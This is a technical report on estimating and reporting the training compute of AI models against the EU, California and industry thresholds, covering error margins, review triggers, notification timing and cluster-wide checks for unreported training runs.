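| Composer 2.5 | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning | 85% of the compute budget |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, since some are in operations and others in machine time. The R1-Zero figure comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. The faster rate can't last once the two are similar in size, because it would require a tenfold larger budget every few months. But even a short period of growth at that rate could make reinforcement learning the largest stage.

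Some experimental evidence also suggests that larger compute budgets favour spending a greater share on reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on chess games and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the reinforcement learning share that solved the most puzzles on the first try rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. The largest pretraining run in the study used about a millionth of the compute of the example model's, so the percentages may not carry over to large models.

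Tülu 405B is an example of a model for which one training stage can be ignored when adding up compute. Erben and colleagues use it to support a general rule that providers needn't track minor techniques in detail if these add up to less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks. The Frontier Model Forum allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

A 20% allowance is too generous near a threshold. The developer of a model that took 10.5×10^25 FLOP could leave out 1.9×10^25 as minor and report 8.6×10^25. It is safer to give every stage an edge and use rough figures for the small ones. An upper estimate of 10^21 FLOP for a preference stage takes a minute to calculate and can't affect the outcome.

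### Combining separately pretrained models

The lineage sum counts a shared base once, but separately pretrained models have no shared base. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, as the experts in a single mixture-of-experts model. They recommend counting only the largest, which gives 10^25 FLOP, because the combination mostly reuses the ten models' existing abilities. The European Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights that a model combines or starts from, which gives 10^26 FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum also adds up the compute of all ten models, provided that the developer trains the combined model further.

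Counting only the largest model's compute is hard to defend. Another of Erben and colleagues' rules requires adding up all the distinct compute when a developer averages the weights of models trained on different data. The same ten models could count as 10^26 FLOP if the developer averaged them and as 10^25 if it made them into experts. Erben and colleagues concede that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, although they had seen no evidence of this. If the example developer combined its model with another that took 5×10^25 FLOP, the total would be 13.6×10^25 under the Commission's rule but still 8.6×10^25 under theirs.

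Their rule reflects a reasonable concern, since two models of equal size are rarely twice as capable when combined. But that is a reason for the regulator to examine what the combined model can do, and the developer can mention the concern when reporting the full sum. California's statute doesn't settle the question, because it refers to "the original training run" and a combined model has several.

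### New model or new version

Adding up a model's training compute requires deciding which versions count as the same model, and developers may release updates every few weeks. The European Commission takes a broad view, in which a model's life begins at the start of its large pretraining run. Everything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release, counts as part of the same model, so the compute total carries over to new versions.

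The example model and the coding model would then be one model with two sets of weights, and the guidelines don't explain how to total its branches. Counting each release separately gives 8.6×10^25 and 5.3×10^25 FLOP, while counting every edge in the family gives 9.1×10^25. All three are above the European threshold. But if a base took 0.8×10^25 FLOP and each of two branches added 0.15×10^25, each release would total 0.95×10^25, just below the threshold, and the family would total 1.1×10^25, just above it. Separate totals seem closer to the purpose of the rule, because neither branch improved the other. A developer in this position should still ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before relying on separate totals.

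California treats a model's compute total separately from whether a modified version needs a new report. Developers must publish a report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and large developers must explain in their published plans how they decide which modifications are substantial. A short fine-tuning run that made a frontier model much better at breaking into computers might well qualify, even though it barely changed the compute total.

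The Frontier Model Forum suggests another way to limit reporting. If several variants of one base model pass a threshold, the developer would report only the best of them in each period of, for example, six months. The developer may decide which is best from benchmarks or its own overall judgement. This avoids a lot of repetitive work, but it could leave out the variant that most needs examining. Both of the example developer's models exceed its internal review threshold of 5×10^25 FLOP. If the general model scored better overall, the coding model might go unreported, even though it could be more useful for a cyberattack. The rule also doesn't reduce the accounting, since the developer still has to add up the compute for every variant to find out which ones pass.

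### When another company modifies the model

Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission calls this an indicative criterion for a significant change in the model. Suppose an outside company, and not the original developer, carried out some of the later stages in the example:

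| Work by the outside company | Compute added (FLOP) | Compute behind the starting weights (FLOP) | Ratio | More than a third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 1.8×10^25 | 4.8×10^25 | 38% | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning after continued pretraining | 2.0×10^25 | 6.6×10^25 | 30% | No |
| Both stages | 3.8×10^25 | 4.8×10^25 | 79% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning for coding | 0.5×10^25 | 4.8×10^25 | 10% | No |

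The reinforcement learning takes more compute than the continued pretraining but falls below the threshold, because it starts from a model with a larger compute total. If three companies in a row each added 30% to the model's total compute, the total would more than double without any of them becoming a provider.

If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it must use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, and all four rows in the table would exceed it, even the fine-tuning for coding. A company that modifies a large model therefore has good reason to ask the original developer for its total.

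A new provider's documentation needs to cover only the modification. But if the original model was classed as having systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

When the Commission wrote the guidelines in July 2025, it expected few modifications to pass the one-third test, but Cursor's appear to pass it easily. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base. Cursor's own training would then have used three times as much compute as the original. For Composer 2.5, The Decoder reports Cursor's figure that additional training made up 85% of the total, or nearly six times the original. Neither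 account explains what Cursor counted, but the figures would have to be wrong by a wide margin for the ratio to fall below a third.

California counts the original training run together with later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose the example developer released its weights and another company added 1.5×10^25 FLOP. That is 17% of the original compute, so the company wouldn't become a provider in Europe. Under California's rule, the total would be 10.1×10^25 FLOP, so the result would apparently be a frontier model.

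It is less clear whether the model would have a frontier developer. The statute defines one as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The original developer used 8.6×10^25 FLOP and the second company used 1.5×10^25, so on a literal reading neither qualifies. A court could instead attribute the original run's compute to the second company, since the statute includes that run in the model's total. A company that plans to build on a large open model should get legal advice before it starts training, because its duties may begin at that point.

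### Starting weights with an unknown history

Many developers start from open weights whose training compute nobody has published. Leaving that figure blank treats it as zero, so the total includes only the training done afterward. The developer should enter a range instead.

Suppose the starting model is dense, with 30 billion parameters and an undisclosed amount of training data. The European Commission lists two much smaller models that were trained on 36 trillion tokens, so 36 trillion is a plausible high figure. Training the starting model on that many tokens would take about 6.5×10^24 FLOP, while 10 trillion tokens would take 1.8×10^24. If the developer adds 5×10^24 FLOP of its own, the new model's total is between 6.8×10^24 and 1.15×10^25, and it may have passed the European threshold.

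The developer's own training is more than a third of even the high figure, so it has become a provider at either end of the range. The total is also far below 10^26. The developer needs a better estimate only to tell whether the total crosses 10^25, and it can ask the original company for one or look for clues in that company's technical report. Until it has an answer, it should use the high figure to decide on an internal review.

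### Models without a final run

Some models never reach an end point because the developer keeps training them after release. Erben and colleagues warn that this makes the term "training run" ambiguous. The developer can still close an edge at each released checkpoint, or weekly if releases are more frequent, and calculate a total for that checkpoint.

What happens to the total depends on where each update starts. Suppose the example developer spends 0.03×10^25 FLOP on an update every week:

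| Each weekly update starts from | Total after 10 weeks (FLOP) | Total after 47 weeks (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The previous week's weights | 8.9×10^25 | 10.01×10^25 |
| The original example model | 8.63×10^25 | 8.63×10^25 |

In the first row, each update builds on the previous one, and the 47th takes the model past 10^26, although each adds only about 0.3%. In the second row, each update replaces the previous one, so every released model has just one update among its ancestors. The cluster does the same amount of work in both cases, and the scheduler's log would look almost identical, so only the record of which checkpoint each job loaded distinguishes them.

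The total compute of a chain of updates may also overstate what the model has gained, because a later update can overwrite what an earlier one taught. But old training still counts under all of the counting rules, so the developer has to keep adding each update's compute to the total. The developer also has to plan ahead for the American threshold, which depends partly on intent. A developer that schedules a full year of chained weekly updates is planning to add 1.56×10^25 FLOP, and arguably intends from the first week to train a frontier model.

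## Estimating the error and deciding when to send a run to review

The example model would pass the American threshold if its real compute were 16% higher than the estimate of 8.6×10^25 FLOP. To judge how likely that is, the developer needs a figure for the probable error. It also needs a rule for how close to a threshold a run can get before somebody reviews it.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

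Random errors, such as those in clock speed readings, differ from one reading to the next, so they mostly cancel out over a long run. Pedersen and colleagues point out that a chip's clock can change by hundreds of megahertz several times a second, while each reading captures a single moment. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. If one reading is typically 4% off, then with a reading every 30 seconds, the average would be about 0.4% off after 50 minutes and about 0.01% off after 70 days.

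Shared errors push every reading in the same direction. If the developer divides by the wrong maximum clock speed, every reading may be 8% too low, and the total will also be 8% too low, no matter how many readings there are.

| Source of error | Typical size | Effect on the estimate | Averages out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock readings | About 0.4% after 50 minutes | Either way | Yes |
| Padding of matrices | 2–3%, sometimes 9% | Too high | No |
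| Restarts and lost steps | A few per cent, up to about 15% | Too high | No |
| Attention missing from the 6ND formula | 2–7% with mostly short sequences, far more with long ones | Too low | No |
| Recomputation left in the count | Up to a third | Too high | No |
| Utilisation borrowed from another stage | Up to a factor of two or more | Either way | No |
| Wrong number format or faulty formula | A factor of 1.6 to 4 | Either way | No |
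| Missing jobs | Any size | Too low | No |

Only the first of these averages out, so collecting more of the same readings rarely helps much. A second estimate that doesn't share the fault is more useful. Unlike the others, the last two rows are mistakes for the developer to find and correct, because a margin wide enough to allow for them on every run would make the estimate useless.

### The example model's error

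The hardware formula multiplies several quantities, each with its own error. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of training AI models, combines such errors by squaring each percentage, adding the squares and taking the square root. If the developer knows the number of chips to within 2%, the training time to within 4% and the utilisation to within 9%, the combined error is √(2² + 4² + 9²), or about 10%. This method works only if the errors are independent.

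An error of 10% is reasonable for the example's pretraining and continued pretraining, but reinforcement learning is harder to measure. Chen and colleagues report utilisation of 85.0 ± 1.2% for continued pretraining, but 35.0 ± 16.5% and 56.3 ± 19.3% for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning spreads are 47% and 34% of their averages, so 40% is a fair allowance for a developer without detailed records. A developer that logged the whole stage could probably reduce this error, since some of the spread may be variation from step to step. Assuming one utilisation figure for every stage would produce a much larger error. Chen and colleagues' total was about 2.2 times what they would have calculated with 30% throughout.

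| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Error | Error (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.8×10^25 | 10% | 0.48×10^25 |
| Continued pretraining | 1.8×10^25 | 10% | 0.18×10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0×10^25 | 40% | 0.80×10^25 |

If the three errors are independent, the developer again takes the square root of the sum of squares, this time using the last column, and the total is (8.6 ± 0.95)×10^25 FLOP. If the errors all move together, for example because every stage uses the same wrong peak figure, the developer adds them, and the total is (8.6 ± 1.46)×10^25 FLOP.

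If we treat these errors as standard deviations of a normal distribution, the model has a 7% chance of exceeding 10^26 FLOP in the first case and a 17% chance in the second. The true chance is probably between the two. Pretraining and continued pretraining use the same software and much the same calculation, so their errors are probably correlated, while the error in reinforcement learning has more separate causes. On that assumption, the chance is about 9%.

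Reinforcement learning accounts for less than a quarter of the compute but most of the uncertainty. If the developer cut the pretraining error from 10% to 5%, the 7% chance would fall only to 5%. Cutting the reinforcement learning error from 40% to 15%, perhaps by recovering the count of generated tokens, would lower the chance to 1%.

These percentages assume that the developer has found every large mistake. If there is a one-in-twenty chance that it has overlooked something big enough to put the true total above 10^26, such as a missing job, the 7% becomes about 12%. The percentages also depend on what the developer counts. Including the synthetic data raises the estimate to 9.2×10^25 and the chance of exceeding 10^26 to between 20% and 29%. Whether to include it is a question of legal interpretation, so the developer should report a separate range for each way of counting instead of one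 range that covers them all.

### The 30%, 20% and 5% rules

The European Commission accepts any estimation method if the provider believes, to the best of its judgement, that the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It expects the provider to document the method, assumptions and uncertainties. The margin applies to the total, so a 40% error in one stage is acceptable if the total stays within 30%. For the example model, the margin covers 6.0×10^25 to 11.2×10^25 FLOP.

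The guidelines don't specify how confident the provider must be. The example's real total has about a 99% chance of falling within the margin if the errors are independent, and about a 92% chance if they are correlated. Either probability seems high enough for a "best judgement".

A provider that estimates 1.1×10^25 FLOP can't treat its model as below the 10^25 threshold just because the margin of error extends below it. A provider that estimates 0.9×10^25 may still have to notify, since the guidelines call for a notice when passing the threshold is "reasonably likely". Notifying is safer unless the provider can narrow the range.

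Some allowance for error is unavoidable. Erben and colleagues note that even the chips' drivers and the software's compiler can affect the count. Casper and colleagues compare compute estimates to "fair value" in financial accounting, which companies estimate when an asset has no exact price. They suggest that regulators publish acceptable margins of error along with approved methods and templates.

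The other two rules, the Frontier Model Forum's 5% and Erben and colleagues' 20%, limit how much a developer can leave out. The Forum's examples of what can be left out are small operations inside the model, such as normalisation and the network that chooses which experts to use. Under the 20% rule, the provider would certify that the components it hasn't tracked in detail stay below the limit.

The 20% comes from the disagreement between the two estimation methods. The average gap of 1.4 times puts each estimate about 18% from their geometric mean, and Erben and colleagues rounded this up. They reason that anything smaller would be indistinguishable from noise. But an omission always lowers the total, whereas noise can also raise it. They also argue that thresholds distinguish models that differ tenfold, so even a doubling from 2×10^25 to 4×10^25 FLOP wouldn't matter much. That is a fair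 point about where to put a threshold, but it doesn't help a developer whose model is 16% away from one.

Small exclusions can add up. Suppose the developer ignores any item below 2% of the total, and the example model has ten of them, each about 0.15×10^25 FLOP. They might include several rounds of preference training, a few small datasets and some short repairs to the model's behaviour. Together they come to 1.5×10^25 FLOP, which brings the true total to 10.1×10^25 FLOP. The omission is 15% of that total, so the 20% rule would allow it, but the Forum's rule wouldn't.

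Rough estimates solve most of this problem. If the developer includes rough estimates of all ten items, each with an independent error of 50%, they add only about 0.24×10^25 FLOP to the uncertainty, while leaving the items out undercounts the run by 1.5×10^25 FLOP. The developer needs these estimates anyway to certify that the items stay below 20%, so the rule saves less work than it seems to.

A report that excludes some compute should estimate how much. For example, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 GPU-hours for the training stages behind a released model, and states that this excludes tests, discarded runs, retries, experimental branches and translation by a model. Without figures, a reader can't tell whether these would add 5% or double the total. Some of the excluded compute may also count under the European rules, because translations that a model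 writes for private training data are synthetic data.

The same list measures one stage by allocated cluster time instead, which includes startup and recovery. This matters much less because the stage is only 9% of the total. Even if a fifth of its time were startup and recovery, the total would be less than 2% too high.

### Setting an internal trigger

A developer can allow for error by starting its review below the legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If the actual compute could be 30% above the estimate, the review should start when the estimate reaches 10^26 ÷ 1.3, or about 7.7×10^25 FLOP. The example model's estimate reaches that level midway through reinforcement learning.

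A lower trigger catches more models that are over the threshold, but it also sends more models that aren't over it to review. This table gives the chances for two hypothetical models. In each cell, the first figure assumes an error of 11% and the second assumes 17%. These percentages are the example model's two errors as shares of its total.

| Internal trigger (FLOP) | Chance of missing a model that really used 10^26 | Chance of reviewing a model that really used 7×10^25 |
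|---|---|---|
| 5.0×10^25 | Under 1% / under 1% | Over 99% / 95% |
| 7.7×10^25 | 2% / 9% | 18% / 28% |
| 9.0×10^25 | 18% / 28% | Under 1% / 5% |
| 10.0×10^25 | 50% / 50% | Under 1% / under 1% |

Using the legal threshold itself as the trigger for review would miss half of the models that are exactly at it. The best trigger depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A false alarm takes up staff time and may delay a release. A missed crossing can mean breaking the law and training a powerful model without the planned precautions. If a missed crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should review any model with more than about a 5% chance of being over the threshold. The example model would qualify for review even if its chance were only 7%.

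A safety review prompted by a false alarm can also be useful, because a model that took 7×10^25 FLOP may be nearly as capable as one that took 10^26. The developer can avoid some unnecessary reviews by starting with a recount, which may take a day or two, and doing a full safety review only if the recount is inconclusive. The Forum similarly suggests using a rough hardware estimate to narrow down which models need a precise one. A run on 1,000 H100s for a week can't exceed 6×10^23 FLOP even at peak speed, so the developer can rule it out without measuring its utilisation.

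The trigger also has to leave time for the review. At its pretraining pace, the example cluster performs about 0.07×10^25 FLOP a day, or 2.1×10^25 in 30 days. If training continues during a 30-day review, the trigger has to drop from 7.7×10^25 to 5.6×10^25 FLOP. This reduces the safety margin of the developer's existing trigger, 5×10^25, from 2.7×10^25 to 0.6×10^25 FLOP.

### Forecasting the total

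A trigger based on compute already used can only work once training is well under way. Applying the same trigger to the forecast total is better. The example developer plans to use 8.6×10^25 FLOP, so it would know before pretraining that the model needs a review. The measured total is then a backup in case the forecast was wrong.

Before training, the developer can forecast each stage's compute from the planned parameters and tokens, or from the planned chips, days and utilisation. If the plan is to train on 40 trillion tokens, slow chips delay the end of the run but barely change the total. In a run planned to last 70 days, chips that are faster than expected process more tokens and raise the total above the forecast. The forecast has to include every planned stage, because a model with a pretraining forecast of 4.8×10^25 FLOP could still pass 5×10^25 in later stages.

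During training, the developer replaces the planned figures with measured ones. The time left before a crossing is:

days left = (threshold − total so far) ÷ daily compute

At the utilisation figures used earlier for reinforcement learning, 10% for generating and 40% for training, the full cluster performs about 0.031×10^25 FLOP a day, and the stage takes 64 days. On day 30, the model's total is about 7.5×10^25 FLOP. At that rate, it would reach 10^26 FLOP on about day 109, well after the planned end.

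The developer should also calculate an early date using high compute figures. If both earlier stages took 10% more compute than estimated and reinforcement learning is taking 40% more, the model crosses the trigger on day 63, just before the run ends. Recalculating both dates every week takes little effort, and a date that keeps moving earlier is a warning even while the total is far below the trigger.

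### When to notify the regulator

Erben and colleagues describe six points at which a developer learns more about how much compute a model will use:

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of notifying then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Approximate model size and the most compute available | Very uncertain |
| Architecture design | 1–3 months before | Model design, rough size and amount of data | Still quite uncertain |
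| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Settings tested on smaller models | The method may still change |
| Commitment of pretraining resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved machines | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements | The developer has already committed major resources |
| End of training | Usually 2–6 months later | The final total | Too late to prevent harm |

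They recommend that the developer give notice when it commits the pretraining resources. By then it has a reliable estimate of the compute but hasn't yet used most of it. A fuller report would follow after training, and another when the model is final. One weakness is that a developer can't easily argue at this stage that its model deserves an exception, because the model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. The developer could only point to similar models or forecast the results.

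Erben and colleagues aren't consistent about how much warning this would give. In their table they estimate days to two weeks before training, but in their summary they give one to three weeks in one place and three to four in another. A regulator that needs a month to prepare an evaluation might not get that much warning.

The timing is similar under the Commission's guidelines, which tell providers to estimate the cumulative total before starting the large pretraining run, because they plan the run and allocate machines beforehand. Under the Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the two-week limit can start as soon as "it becomes known" that the model will pass the threshold. The example developer therefore can't wait until the fifteenth day of pretraining.

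The company may even need to notify before it commits the machines. The exact total is uncertain at the earlier points, but a plan to run 20,000 H100s for 70 days would exceed 10^25 FLOP even at 20% utilisation. Once the company has firmly decided to train the model, it would be hard for it to argue that it doesn't know the run will exceed the threshold. Waiting for the final configuration makes more sense for a model that might finish on either side of the threshold.

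A developer that trains a model continuously doesn't commit to the training at a single moment. Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer give notice when it adopts a training plan that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. If one company builds on another's model, the notice would be due when the combined total is reasonably certain to exceed the threshold.

### When the plan changes

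Suppose the team decides on day 30 of reinforcement learning to extend the run by 50 days. The extension adds about 1.6×10^25 FLOP and raises the forecast to 10.2×10^25. The model would not cross the American threshold until 45 days into the extension, but from the day a manager approves the extension, the developer arguably intends to train a frontier model under the state laws.

The developer should therefore require a new forecast before anyone approves more chips, more days, more data or an additional stage. The request can list the old forecast, the new one and any trigger between them. If the new forecast passes a trigger, the review comes before the approval. Small extensions need the same treatment, because five extensions of ten days have the same effect as one of 50 days.

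In Europe, the example model passed the threshold long before, and the developer has already sent its notice. The guidelines explicitly require a second notice only if the Commission has accepted the model as an exception and the facts behind that decision change substantially. But providers also have to keep their technical documentation up to date, including the training compute, so the developer should correct the figure there. Sending the Commission the new estimate as well would take little effort.

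### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer who receives only the figure 8.6×10^25 can't tell whether to worry about it. In the itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose, the entry for each activity would also give its purpose, the calculation and the result. For a notice before training, Erben and colleagues would add the machines allocated to each stage, the expected utilisation, the shortest and longest planned durations, and a timetable. For the example model, the main page of such a report might contain:

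| Item | Example model |
|---|---|
| Estimate and range | 8.6×10^25 FLOP, or 7.1 to 10.1×10^25 if the errors move together |
| Chance of exceeding 10^26 | 7–17%, or 20–29% with synthetic data |
| Main source of uncertainty | Reinforcement learning |
| Work left out | Recomputation (2.6×10^25), a discarded branch (1.0×10^25) and synthetic data (0.6×10^25), with the reason for each |
| Forecast | Run ends on day 64 of reinforcement learning; would cross 10^26 on day 109 if it continued |
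| Decision needed | Whether to recount reinforcement learning before release, and whether to allow any extension |

To support this page, the reviewer needs both estimates for each stage, an explanation of any large gap between them, and the list of runs in the model's lineage. Complete logs from every chip would be too much to read. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept the average number of active chips, their average utilisation, and the total running time. An internal reviewer can ask for more, and should trace a few randomly chosen attempts back to the original logs, because averages don't show whether the developer assigned a job to the wrong run.

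## Checking attributed compute against the whole cluster

A developer can have an accurate total for every run it knows about and still be missing a run. The checks described so far start from a job, checkpoint or model that somebody has already identified. Comparing a hardware estimate with a design estimate can reveal an error in a run's total, but nobody makes either estimate for a run that nobody has identified. To find such a run, the developer has to start from all the compute the cluster performed and subtract the compute that the developer can explain.

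### What remains after subtraction

The developer calculates the cluster's total use over a fixed period. It then subtracts the declared training runs, inference (running finished models, mostly for customers), experiments, idle time and maintenance. The remainder is unattributed compute.

Suppose the example developer owns 100,000 H100s altogether and they average 35% of peak, with idle hours counted as zero. In 30 days, they perform:

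100,000 × 2.59×10^6 s × 989×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.35 ≈ 9×10^25 FLOP

Over 90 days, that comes to about 2.7×10^26 FLOP, which the developer might divide like this:

| Use over 90 days | Accelerator-hours (millions) | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | 110 | 17.6×10^25 |
| Inference | 45 | 4.0×10^25 |
| Experiments | 30 | 3.9×10^25 |
| Idle time | 14 | Almost none |
| Maintenance | 6 | Almost none |
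| Unattributed | 11 | 1.35×10^25 |
| Whole cluster | 216 | 26.9×10^25 |

The unexplained 5% is 1.35×10^25 FLOP, which is more than the European threshold and nearly as much as the example model's margin below 10^26. A tolerance of a few per cent is therefore too loose for a cluster this large. To keep the remainder below 10^25 FLOP, the developer has to explain more than 96% of the compute.

The remainder is an upper limit on the compute a missing run could have used in those 90 days. It doesn't show that a run is missing, because it may consist of thousands of small jobs. Grouping the unexplained jobs the same way as jobs with missing tags can show whether any of them belong to one long run. The developer should also carry the unexplained jobs forward into the next quarter, since a run can span both.

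The hours are more reliable than the FLOP because the developer knows how many chips it has and how long the period lasted, while the FLOP total also depends on utilisation. A 10% error in the cluster's FLOP would be 2.7×10^25 FLOP, twice the remainder in the table, so it makes sense to balance the hours first.

### How compute accounting developed

This kind of check grew out of proposals for monitoring cloud customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) introduced "compute accounting" to estimate how much compute a customer has used. A cloud company can make a theoretical estimate from its billing records by assuming a utilisation figure, or an empirical one from hardware readings. The customer's total is an upper limit on the compute used in any single training run, so the company doesn't need to know what the customer was doing.

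Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 FLOP. The hardware formula gives about 38,000. A cloud company that looked only at customers with 60,000 or more would miss some that could pass the threshold.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, extended the term to mean comparing a cluster's total use with its declared uses. They were writing about agreements between governments that don't trust each other, so their inspectors would rely on physical measurements, such as power readings, as well as the operator's declarations. They describe three ways to make the comparison:

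| Method | How the inspector estimates total use | How much of it declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed efficiency | Counts active accelerator-hours | The hours that the declared operations would take at an efficient utilisation |
| Measured operations | Estimates operations from power readings | The declared operations, multiplied by an allowance for repeated ones |
| Physical signatures | Counts active accelerator-hours | The hours in which power use or data traffic matches a declared workload |

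The first method can make an honest developer look suspicious if the inspector assumes too high a utilisation. The example model's pretraining took 33.6 million accelerator-hours at 40% utilisation. If the inspector assumed 50%, the declared 4.8×10^25 FLOP would account for only 27 million hours, and a fifth of the run's accelerator-hours would seem to be missing. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a utilisation that operators can achieve in practice, and helping them reach it. A developer checking its own cluster can use its measured utilisation instead.

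The second method requires knowing how many operations a chip performs per unit of energy, which changes with clock speed, number format and the amount of data the chip moves. For the third, the inspector must learn what pattern each workload should produce, either by running it on similar chips or by modelling it. Baker and colleagues say both problems need more research.

Even when the attributed compute adds up to the cluster's total, the developer may have put work in the wrong category. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a data centre whose owner declares 80% inference and 20% training when all of it is training one model. An auditor therefore needs to test some of the descriptions, for instance by re-running short segments of a declared training run from its checkpoints. A developer can already do this on its own machines, but *Mechanisms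 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that making it practical between countries would take one to five years, because the inspectors would need a secure cluster that both sides trust.

### Gaps without a missing run

Recomputation alone can create a gap larger than the European threshold. Suppose the example model's pretraining used full recomputation, and the developer took the cluster's total from the chips' counters but entered pretraining as only the 4.8×10^25 FLOP that the model required. The repeated operations would leave 1.6×10^25 FLOP unexplained. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a similar example, in which a run declared at 10^25 FLOP used 1.5×10^25 on the chips, though that 50% gap is proportionally larger than full recomputation normally causes.

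The solution is to enter the number of operations the chips performed for every item in the balance, and to keep the model's official total separate. The hours also help identify the cause of a gap. A missing job leaves a gap in both the FLOP and the hours, while recomputation leaves one only in the FLOP, because the run's hours are already in the table.

Counting only completed jobs can leave a much larger gap. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that cancelled jobs took up 73.5% of GPU time on a cluster used for a Japanese medical language model, while failed jobs took up only 0.3%. Teams often can't tell in advance how many steps a model needs, so they let the job run and cancel it by hand.

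Records can also be incomplete. On the Slurm cluster described in *OmniPilot* (2026), about 92% of jobs had detailed statistics. That figure doesn't indicate how much compute the other 8% used, so the developer has to look up those jobs' accelerator-hours before deciding whether they matter.

Errors in the opposite direction are more dangerous because they can hide a missing run. If the developer overstated inference by a third, the extra 1.35×10^25 FLOP would cancel the entire remainder. This could easily happen if it estimated inference from reserved hours. *ModelLess* (2026) simulates a week of requests to rarely used AI services. Releasing their GPUs after a minute without a request would have freed them for about 48% of the time. The developer should estimate inference from the number of tokens processed, idle time from telemetry, and maintenance from repair records. It shouldn't fill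 in any of them with whatever number makes the total match.

Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, did a similar accounting of the energy used by the 756 GPUs in a university cluster. Over 31 days, they attributed 93% of that energy to jobs and the rest to unallocated or idle chips. Within jobs that lasted at least two hours, GPUs were idle with no program loaded for 24% of the time and with a program loaded but inactive for another 15%. The study let users opt out and discarded readings that the team couldn't reliably match to a job. A developer looking for a missing run most needs to keep those unmatched readings.

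### Sorting unlabelled jobs

Some of the remaining jobs will have no useful label. The developer can set aside those too small to matter even if their chips ran at peak speed, and use telemetry to sort the rest. Large-scale training usually keeps many chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular bursts of communication between them. During inference, chip activity depends more on when requests arrive.

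Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained software to make this distinction. It uses nine standard readings, including power, temperature and memory use, which NVIDIA's chips can report every second without slowing the work. The team collected them from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, covering training, inference and other work such as scientific simulations and video processing. The software classified 98.2% of 30-second samples correctly and wrongly labeled 3.06% of the non-training samples as training.

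At that rate, 10,000 non-training jobs would produce about 300 false flags if the software judged each job once. If there were also 100 real training jobs, it would find about 99 of them, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. That is acceptable for an internal search, where an engineer can check a flagged job's configuration in a few minutes, but it would be a serious problem if every flag went to a regulator. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high for that purpose.

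The developer also has to turn results for 30-second samples into one decision per job. A 24-hour inference job contains 2,880 samples, and about 88 of them would be false positives at the reported rate. Flagging a job for a single positive sample would therefore flag almost every long job. It is better to require a large share of samples to look like training. This won't remove every mistake, because an unusual inference job may resemble training the whole time.

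The reported accuracy may not apply to a large developer's cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at once, while the jobs that matter most for a threshold use thousands. However, the 98.2% may understate accuracy on ordinary work, because they present it as a result for undisguised workloads but their count of runs seems to include disguised ones. They also report 100% accuracy on new, undisguised workloads when the software had already been trained on data from the same GPU models.

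If a job turns out to be training, the developer has to return to the checkpoint records to identify the model. Jobs classified as inference may also count toward a model if they generated synthetic data.

### Power readings

An outside auditor may not want to rely on telemetry, because the developer controls the software that reports it. Readings from the auditor's own power meter are stronger evidence. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and took ten million readings per second. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it hadn't seen. The result comes from one chip, and fitting probes to 100,000 would be a major undertaking.

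A single meter for the whole building would be far easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes looking for the rhythm of training in the building's power use. In each training step, chips use more power while calculating than while exchanging results. The steps aren't perfectly regular, so the method tracks the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings per second.

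A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day if the developer checks each period separately. Other work with a similar rhythm also sets off the detector. A bigger concern is that Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real data centre, and their simulated runs take roughly one step per second, while the example model takes 43 seconds per step. To detect a run like that reliably, the method would have to search for much slower rhythms or for shorter cycles within each step.

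Disguising a job lowers the detection rate in all three studies. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence when the person running the job has a reason to disguise it.

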